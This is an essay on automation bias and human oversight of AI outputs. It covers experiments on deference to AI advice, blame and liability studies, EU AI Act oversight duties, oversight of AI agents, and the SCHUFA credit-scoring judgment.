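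Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices, so they give reasons that seem plausible for such a choice.

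In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks dispute this reading of the experiment. A shopper who goes along the row from left to right, keeping each new pair if it seems no worse than the one before, will tend to end up with a pair from the right, and can truthfully say that she didn't choose it for its position.

The same objection applies to the analysts. If the agent argued that farmers care about yield per hectare and this convinced an analyst, she is telling the truth when she later gives it as her reason. The questionnaire asked analysts why they chose an option, not who suggested it, and they remembered most of their decisions accurately. Some of the repetition would have occurred anyway, because any statistical method has only a few standard arguments in its favor, but this doesn't explain the near-identical wording.

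The trial therefore gives good evidence that written reasons seldom reveal an AI's influence, and weaker evidence that people are unaware of it. A more direct test would be to ask each analyst whether she would have chosen differently if the agent had favoured the other option. If the analysts said yes far less than about 72% of the time, they would, as a group, be underestimating the agent's effect on them.

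Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence. A benefits office that required caseworkers to declare when an AI assistant had affected a decision would probably undercount those decisions, even if every caseworker answered honestly. A record of what the assistant told them, and when, would be better evidence.

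### When following the AI is not a mistake

Both options were defensible in every choice, so the analysts did not over-rely on the agent in the sense of accepting wrong advice. The trial had no human adviser for comparison. Professionals regularly accept good arguments from colleagues, and the analysts might have followed a well-prepared colleague just as often.

The analysts who used the agent also did better work than those who didn't. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. Six of those 11 made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The difference in errors is large, but the analysts chose their own groups, and those who declined to use the agent may have differed in skill or approach. Anthropic also sells the product that performed well in this comparison.

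*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a smaller and less reassuring study, in which 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often left parts unfinished so that they could break the task into steps and check the agent's work. In Anthropic's trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because expertise can help someone recognise an invalid solution, whereas an expert comparing two sound methods has no mistake to find.

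Even so, following defensible advice can mislead a forum about how a decision was made. Suppose the rules let a caseworker average a claimant's irregular income over either three months or twelve. An AI assistant suggests three and explains why, and she copies the explanation into the file. Her reasons may be good, and a tribunal could uphold the decision. But if the assistant suggests three months in every file, that in effect becomes the policy of the whole office, though no manager approved it. Claimants whose best months were recent would lose money, and each file would appear to contain one caseworker's own judgement.

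The agent in the trial chose the same five options in 91% of test runs when it had no assigned preference. Ten analysts who used it and agreed might therefore all be repeating one opinion. The same could be true of a senior officer who reviews the caseworker's decision using the assistant the caseworker used. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues conclude that a signature on a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgement. They suggest that agents present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view first.

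Running the alternative analyses is a more reliable check because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Turner says that before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses of the farming data, which an agent could run in minutes. If 15 of them put the benefit above the board's threshold, it matters little who persuaded whom. If only eight do, the board should know that its decision depends on those choices, and the analyst should have to defend them.

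### The moral crumple zone

Even a reader who gives a complete account may get more than a fair share of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

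One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. They made serious errors, but blaming only them overlooks the decisions that put them in that position.

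In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

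Vasquez failed to perform a real duty, so she was not an innocent operator taking all the blame. The crash still shows how differently criminal law can treat an operator and the people who decided what controls the operator would have.

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested the idea in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a car's software shared control. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had, participants blamed the person more than the machine. This supports Elish's argument only in part, since people did blame the software when the driver had done nothing wrong. But after a failure, investigators can nearly always find something the operator might have done better.

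The pattern also appears in medicine. Johns Hopkins researchers wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls how the technology is used. The researchers noted that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulator, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

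The court files on serious failures are more mixed. Detroit paid Robert Williams, and a minister paid the fines over the Dutch systems, so organisations often pay even if employees get the public blame. Also, not everyone who takes the blame is a crumple zone in Elish's sense. The lawyers in *Mata* had weeks in which they could have looked up their cases. A caseworker with four minutes a file and a manager who discourages overrides fits her description much better.

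### Mock juries and a missed brain bleed

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how an AI's findings affect whether people consider a radiologist legally liable. More than 1,300 American adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient died. The participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

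The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient's side:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
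| The AI flagged the abnormality, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. When the AI had caught the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share siding against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than with no AI. When the AI missed it too, the share was not significantly lower than with no AI. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI may therefore be worse off than one who misses something with no AI involved, as Bernstein put it in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

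Part of this increase is reasonable. A radiologist who dismissed a warning is more at fault than one who had no warning, because the two made different decisions. How much more depends on how often the warning is right, which participants in the fourth row had no way of knowing.

In the bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms cut the share who sided against the radiologist by 24 percentage points. In the cancer case, the drop was under 6 points and not statistically significant. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, treats the error rates as mitigating the harsher judgement of the radiologist. This is true of the bleed case but less certain for the cancer case.

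Participants may even have given the error rate too much weight. If half of the AI's flags are right, a flag means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. If bleeds are present in only one scan in 20, say, the flag has raised the chance from 5% to 50%. Yet participants who knew that half the flags were false alarms were no harsher than those who had read nothing about AI, perhaps because they took the figure to mean that the AI was no better than a coin toss. Jurors would need to know both how often the flags are right and how common bleeds are to judge how much weight the warning deserved.

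These figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose in court. Participants read a short summary, heard no competing expert witnesses, and did not deliberate with other jurors. More than half sided against the radiologist even when no AI was involved, whereas physicians win most malpractice trials that reach an American jury. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because only the information about AI changed. Expert witnesses might reduce those differences by explaining false alarms, or increase them by presenting the AI's flag as proof that anyone could have seen the bleed.

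### Reading the scan twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment, tested whether radiologists could protect themselves by changing how they work. It describes a 50-year-old patient with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse.

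Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked at the scan before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the single-reading group, 74.7% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 52.9% in the double-reading group. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

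AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* compares the 52.9% with 56.3% for a radiologist who had not used AI. The 56.3% matches the result of the earlier experiment and appears to be taken from it, so the two figures come from different participants and are only roughly comparable. AuntMinnie also says participants penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but the radiologist in both versions rejected a correct finding. Participants seem to have cared whether the radiologist had formed an independent view before disagreeing.

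The second reading did not help this patient. Participants gave the radiologist credit for a careful procedure, which is a sensible way to judge someone who had to decide under uncertainty. But a hospital can't assume that the same procedure will make diagnoses more accurate, because recording an answer first helped in the experiment with meal photographs but not in the one with heart sounds. If a hospital introduces double reading mainly for legal protection, a rushed radiologist could open each scan for a few seconds and record "normal", leaving evidence in the file of an independent judgement that nobody had really made.

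Double reading also takes time, which Bettelheim identifies as the main practical question. The answer probably varies between departments. A hospital could require two readings only where a miss would be most dangerous, such as before a patient receives t-PA.

### Whether expecting to answer for a decision helps

Readers might check more carefully if they know that someone will question them later. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a flight simulation like the one in their earlier research. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of the events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions than students who did not expect to answer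 for anything.

The benefit depended on what the students would have to justify. Making them answerable for other parts of the job, such as their response time, did not have the same effect. Most offices measure speed closely. A caseworker who answers every week for the number of files she closes, and perhaps once a year for a wrongful suspension, is under the less useful kind of accountability pressure.

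Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance in a simulator, and found no effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The warning may have added little because pilots already worked under constant inspection.

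Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that for accountability to encourage self-critical thought, people must learn before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and they must not know the audience's own view. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and concerned more with how people decided than with the result. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

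These conditions explain why the same pressure might improve a student's work in a simulator and worsen a decision elsewhere. The students knew only that the experimenter hoped they would perform well. The American judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before an election could guess what voters would punish. They were more accountable in Bovens's sense, since voters could remove them, but they did not use the tool noticeably better.

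People who learn only after a decision that they must justify it may also give a less accurate account of their reasons. A caseworker who isn't told she must justify a suspension until the claimant appeals will search the file for reasons that support it, and an AI assistant can supply several in seconds. An office that wants her actual reasons should ask for them while she is deciding, whether or not she follows the AI.

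### How blame encourages deference

The mock-jury results give physicians a selfish reason to agree with an AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan is normal and the AI flags it. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is right. She will protect herself best by acting on the flag when

*q* × (blame for a missed abnormality) > (1 − *q*) × (blame for a needless follow-up)

The same calculation applies to the patient's interests, with harm in place of blame. If a missed abnormality does 19 times as much harm as a needless follow-up, the doctor should act whenever *q* exceeds 5%. If she expects 99 times as much blame for the miss, she will act whenever it exceeds 1%. For flags with a 2% chance of being right, she will order an average of 50 follow-ups to find one abnormality, although on these assumptions the follow-ups do more harm than good. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he is concerned about such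 defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

Agreeing with the AI is not always the cautious choice. If it wrongly flags a brain bleed in a stroke patient and the radiologist agrees, the patient may not get a drug that could have prevented permanent disability. Bernstein's two experiments measured blame for wrongly rejecting the AI's finding, but neither included a radiologist who followed a false alarm.

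An earlier experiment did vary both. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants thought physicians more reasonable if they accepted. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave physicians no similar protection, even though they then provided the standard treatment. Rejecting the AI's advice sometimes made physicians seem less reasonable and never clearly helped them, which agrees with the findings from radiology.

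The Polish job-centre clerks and the American physicians who used the prescription-monitoring system felt similar pressure. When readers give in to it, the log records their agreement but not the pressure behind it. Managers then take the increased agreement as a sign that the system is accurate, which makes the next person who disagrees look even more unreasonable.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure would help jurors, who judged the radiologist in the bleed case less harshly when they knew how often the AI raised false alarms. A shield's effect would depend on its wording. If it covered physicians who followed a wrong output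 but not those who rejected a correct one for good reason, physicians would have another incentive to agree with the AI.

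## Legal duties to equip the person who reads the output

Juries and courts usually judge a reader after something has gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates what happens before the reader sees an output. Most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The benefits office's fraud system would very probably count too, because it helps a public authority decide who keeps an essential benefit.

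| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions that let deployers interpret outputs | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
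| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

### What the provider must supply

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the instructions to state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also say how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

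The experiments suggest that the circumstances are the most useful item on this list. Showing people an overall accuracy figure made them accept more predictions without helping them spot the wrong ones, whereas describing a system's weak spots could improve their decisions. But the instructions go to the deployer, and Article 13 does not require anyone to show these descriptions on the caseworker's screen.

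The provider also can't tell her what share of the flags in her office are right, which is the figure she needs most. For the fraud system in the earlier example, that share is about 15% if one claim in a hundred is fraudulent but 67% if one in ten is. The office has to work out that share from its own records.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers design. The provider must deliver the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

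Knowing about a system's flaws has not helped readers much on its own. Skitka's students missed events even though they knew their monitoring aid could make mistakes, and a warning about discrimination seems to have had little effect on the recruiters and bankers in the hiring and lending experiment. A general warning may also make matters worse for readers who, like the Danish physicians, already give the AI too little weight.

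The case for the power to override outputs is stronger, but a provider can grant that power and still require a long form for each rejection. Beck and colleagues found that people let more errors through when rejecting them took extra work.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months.

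Clerks in the Polish job centres had the authority to reject a profile but lacked the time and backing to use it, which is why the word "support" in Article 26 matters. The article sets no minimum time per file and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A court could still decide that four minutes a file is not "necessary support".

The duty to monitor fits the evidence better, because an organisation that compares results across many cases can notice a decline that individual readers miss. Most readers in the heart-sound experiment missed the decline.

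The logging duty is weaker. A system-generated log may record the flag but not the caseworker's reasons or the outcome of the claim. Keeping logs for six months would cover the hypothetical claimant's appeal, which took four, but would not have helped the Dutch parliamentary committee, which reported years after the tax administration's decisions.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces on camera. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. However, EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. The exemption can therefore cover police face-recognition searches, which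 have led to well-documented wrongful arrests.

A second person helps only if the two people's mistakes are independent. Suppose one checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Two who err independently will both confirm only 4%, but if the same resemblance misleads both of them, the figure stays close to 20%. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two ways of organising such a check in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The second person can review the first one's decision, or each can decide without knowing the other's answer. Only the second arrangement prevents one from copying the other.

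When police search recorded footage, Article 26 also forbids them to base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output. An arrest based on a match alone would presumably break this rule. In Detroit, though, the police could have pointed to the line-up as further evidence. The Detroit settlement is stricter on this point because it requires independent evidence before a line-up takes place.

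### Later dates and a softer literacy duty

The high-risk duties were set to apply to most stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervisory authorities. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the fixed dates replaced a Commission proposal to tie the start to when supporting measures were ready. The duties will therefore begin even if the standards are late again.

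Many systems will have longer to comply, because if a provider puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. A bank could buy another copy of an unchanged credit-scoring system in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to train the staff who read its scores. Providers that often update their software will probably lose this exemption quickly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a benefits office that already uses a fraud system may have almost four more years.

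The regulation also rewrote Article 4. The original required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any individual's level. According to the recitals, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. A&O Shearman calls the new duty an "obligation of means", which requires a deployer to make an effort but not to achieve a result.

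The change is smaller than it appears because the original wording already required only best efforts. But a deployer can now more easily defend training that doesn't change its caseworkers' decisions, such as an annual video. The EDPS reports that letting people experience a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. The European Commission could include such exercises in the practical examples it must now publish.

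The newly added Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This may help deployers check the people who read the outputs. For example, an office needs such data to learn whether its caseworkers clear wrongly flagged claimants equally often in each group. The recitals support this use by mentioning bias that results from deployers' actions, but Article 4a does not require such checks.

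The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the reforms "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act still demands too much. But the postponement does affect the people who read the outputs of high-risk systems, because until the new dates the Act does not oblige their employers to give them the competence, authority and support that Article 26 describes.

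### Proving that automation bias occurred

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it places the duty on the right party. Article 14 binds the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, but research also traces automation bias to workload, training and the working environment, which the deployer controls. For example, a provider could warn readers about over-reliance, but the office that buys the system could still allow them only four minutes per file.

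Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together. They argue that since automation bias is important enough for the Act to name, the "competence, training and support" that deployers must provide should include help in recognising it. They call this reading plausible but not certain. They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty by just printing a notice, which they reject because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

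Proving a breach is harder than assigning the duty, because a suspension looks the same whether or not the flag caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier note that researchers usually need many decisions to establish a bias, but a court case often concerns only one. Repeating the decision under experimental conditions would usually cost too much. They conclude that courts will have to rely on experts who review the conditions in which staff worked, for example by checking what they were told about automation bias and how quickly they approved each output.

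This evidence can show that an office made automation bias likely. That may be enough to establish a breach of Article 26, because the article concerns the conditions of oversight. The same evidence is much less useful for establishing whether the flag caused this particular suspension, which a claimant seeking compensation might have to prove.

Laux and Ruschemeier go too far when they also suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence of a breach. Cognitive forcing only partly undid the effect of wrong advice in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, so a deployer that adopted the best available procedure would still see some automation bias.

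Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from other researchers, a provider of recruitment software promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the provider's threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who accepts the list might be deferring to the software, or might reasonably think the numbers are too small to prove anything. EU discrimination law also need not follow the provider's threshold.

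Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that courts have something to measure conduct against. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the findings, including those on readers who distrust AI too much. This would be better than writing today's remedies into law, but it would also bring researchers' disagreements into court, because a company could cite whichever definition of over-reliance suited it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise finds that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

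### When a person is really involved

California and the United Kingdom both have special rules for automated decisions, so they need a test of whether a person took part in a decision or merely approved it.

Under California's privacy regulations, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the business counts as using automated decision-making technology. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those on loans, jobs and housing, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover only businesses, so they do not apply to a public benefits office.

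The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also covers public bodies. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

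California's test is easier to apply, because an auditor can check a reviewer's training, the files she opened and her power to change the result. An employee who approves scores without knowing what they mean would fail it. But the test mostly measures whether a reviewer had the opportunity to disagree. The analysts in Anthropic's trial could interpret the agent's advice, had the data in front of them and were free to reject any suggestion, yet the agent still determined about 72% of the choices.

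The British test is vaguer, but its reference to profiling brings it closer to measuring how much a score influenced a decision. If a fraud score almost entirely determined a suspension, a caseworker's signature should count for little. To measure the score's influence, an investigator would need to know what caseworkers decide without it, and few organisations run a trial like Dane County's to find out.

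Both tests give organisations a reason to exaggerate the reader's role, because meaningful involvement takes a decision outside the special rules. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, Articles 13, 14 and 26 still apply to a high-risk system even if a person makes the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point to a gap, however. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports an assessment that a person has already completed, but automation bias may make that person change her mind. The Act narrows this gap by always treating systems in those areas as high-risk if they profile people.

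The EDPS would start from the opposite presumption and have deployers treat a system as if it were operating on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It offers this as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law. It cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendation of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. High agreement is a good reason to investigate, but, as the Dane County figures showed, it doesn't prove that people are deferring to the system.

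### Should deployers first show that oversight works?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't supervise algorithms as the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can still promise that a person will catch the mistakes. When that person misses one, the agency and the vendor can blame them.

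Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review the proposal and approve or reject it democratically. This would put the burden on the people who choose the system, rather than on caseworkers who have to compensate for a decision they didn't make.

The Polish and Dutch systems are evidence for his view, since the human reviewers in both gave the people affected little protection. The EDPS agrees that deployers should not use human oversight to justify a defective system.

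Green's first objection is arguably too sweeping. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had independent records and experience, caught some of their tool's errors. Perhaps oversight works under some conditions, and the law should require them. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four such conditions: readers need the means to intervene, access to relevant information, real freedom to act, and intentions that fit the role. The last depends heavily on management. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare data to issue debt notices, staff had targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

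Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it requires oversight in addition to a good system. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain despite them. This answers Green's second objection as the law is written, but in practice the answer depends on authorities enforcing the other requirements.

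His proposal would delay useful systems along with bad ones. Evidence gathered before adoption may also go out of date as readers get used to the system, so one approval should not last forever. Johann Laux, in earlier work that the EDPS summarises, proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be mistaken or biased. Organisations would justify each system in a report, rotate the people who supervise it, share decisions among several people, and test their oversight and publish the results. Affected people could challenge failures in court.

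Deployers can run such tests with a method already used in airport security. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times, and staff learn immediately whether they caught them. The benefits office could do the same by planting wrong flags on invented claims, so that no real claimant loses money. If it planted 100 over a year and caseworkers cleared 60, the true rate at which they clear wrong flags would probably lie between about 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to judge the procedure but not individual caseworkers, because in a team of 20 each would see only five planted flags.

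The office would also have to count how many correct flags its staff clear, since someone who clears every flag will catch every planted error. The test covers only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Even so, it would give a regulator better evidence than a training certificate does, and an expert witness firmer evidence than time stamps.

### Overseeing an agent

The law assumes that a person reads an output, which suits a fraud flag better than an AI agent that may take hundreds of steps to complete a task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person using an agent has to do her own work and supervise the agent at the same time, and that as it keeps asking for permission to continue, she gradually stops paying attention to what she approves. They say more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the more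 an agent does, the less its user practises the skills she needs to check it.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in which providers treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training will reward confident summaries over plans that are easy to check. An accuracy statement in the instructions for use would not reveal this problem, because the approvals would look like evidence of success.

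Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between providers and deployers, as the AI Act does. They say providers should build in pauses before consequential steps, limit what the agent may do without permission and group related actions for review. Deployers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI and stop rewarding them for volume alone. The person who approves the agent's work should not benefit from its approval.

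Limiting the number of approvals could give users much more time to check each one. If a user has half an hour to review 200 permission requests from an agent, she can spend nine seconds on each. If fixed rules handle 180 routine steps, she can spend 90 seconds on each of the other 20. This helps only if the dangerous steps are among those 20, so somebody has to choose the rules carefully and be accountable for them.

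The evidence behind the proposals is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues present the loss of skill more confidently than the conflicting colonoscopy studies justify. Some of the measures they recommend are new, and one, having reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, has had mixed results. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to satisfy the metric. A reviewer whose employer tracks her time could leave the page open while she does something else. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

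Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. They reply to the argument that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by saying that a search engine returns pages for its user to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user must authorise. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but say these won't stop reviewers getting tired or give them expertise they lack. They reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, because current law still requires it and an agent that serves many people will sometimes fail some of them. This doesn't settle how much oversight a very reliable agent would need. Since review takes time, at some point a user would probably do better to review only a few high-stakes steps.

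Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A provider that voluntarily adds pauses could lose customers to one whose agent never interrupts them. A legal duty on every provider would remove that disadvantage. But Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", so its effect will depend largely on how the delayed technical standards define those terms.

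## Legal duties to explain a decision to the person affected

In the European Union, a rejected loan applicant's right to an explanation can depend on how closely the bank's staff followed an automated score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The article does not cover decisions that a bank employee really made, so banks have a reason to exaggerate their staff's role, as do organisations under the Californian and British tests.

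### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

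In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. The score significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, according to the German court that had referred the case.

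The judges also wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position may not produce such scores unless one of the exceptions applies.

The agency's duties therefore depend on how others read its output. Suppose it sends the same score to two banks. One refuses every applicant who scores below a fixed cutoff, while the other treats the score as one factor among many. The agency has made an automated decision about the first bank's applicant but perhaps not about the second's, and it may not know how either bank uses its scores.

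The judgment's effect on an organisation that runs its own system is less clear, because the judges stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection where three parties are involved. A benefits office that both scores claims and decides them could answer a claimant's questions itself, so it might argue that Article 22 does not cover a decision its caseworker has signed.

### Proving how strongly someone relied

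The Court of Justice accepted the German court's finding about lenders' behaviour and did not say what share of refusals would be enough. In another case, someone would have to prove how often lenders refuse, but the applicant sees one refusal, the agency sees none, and only the bank has the figures.

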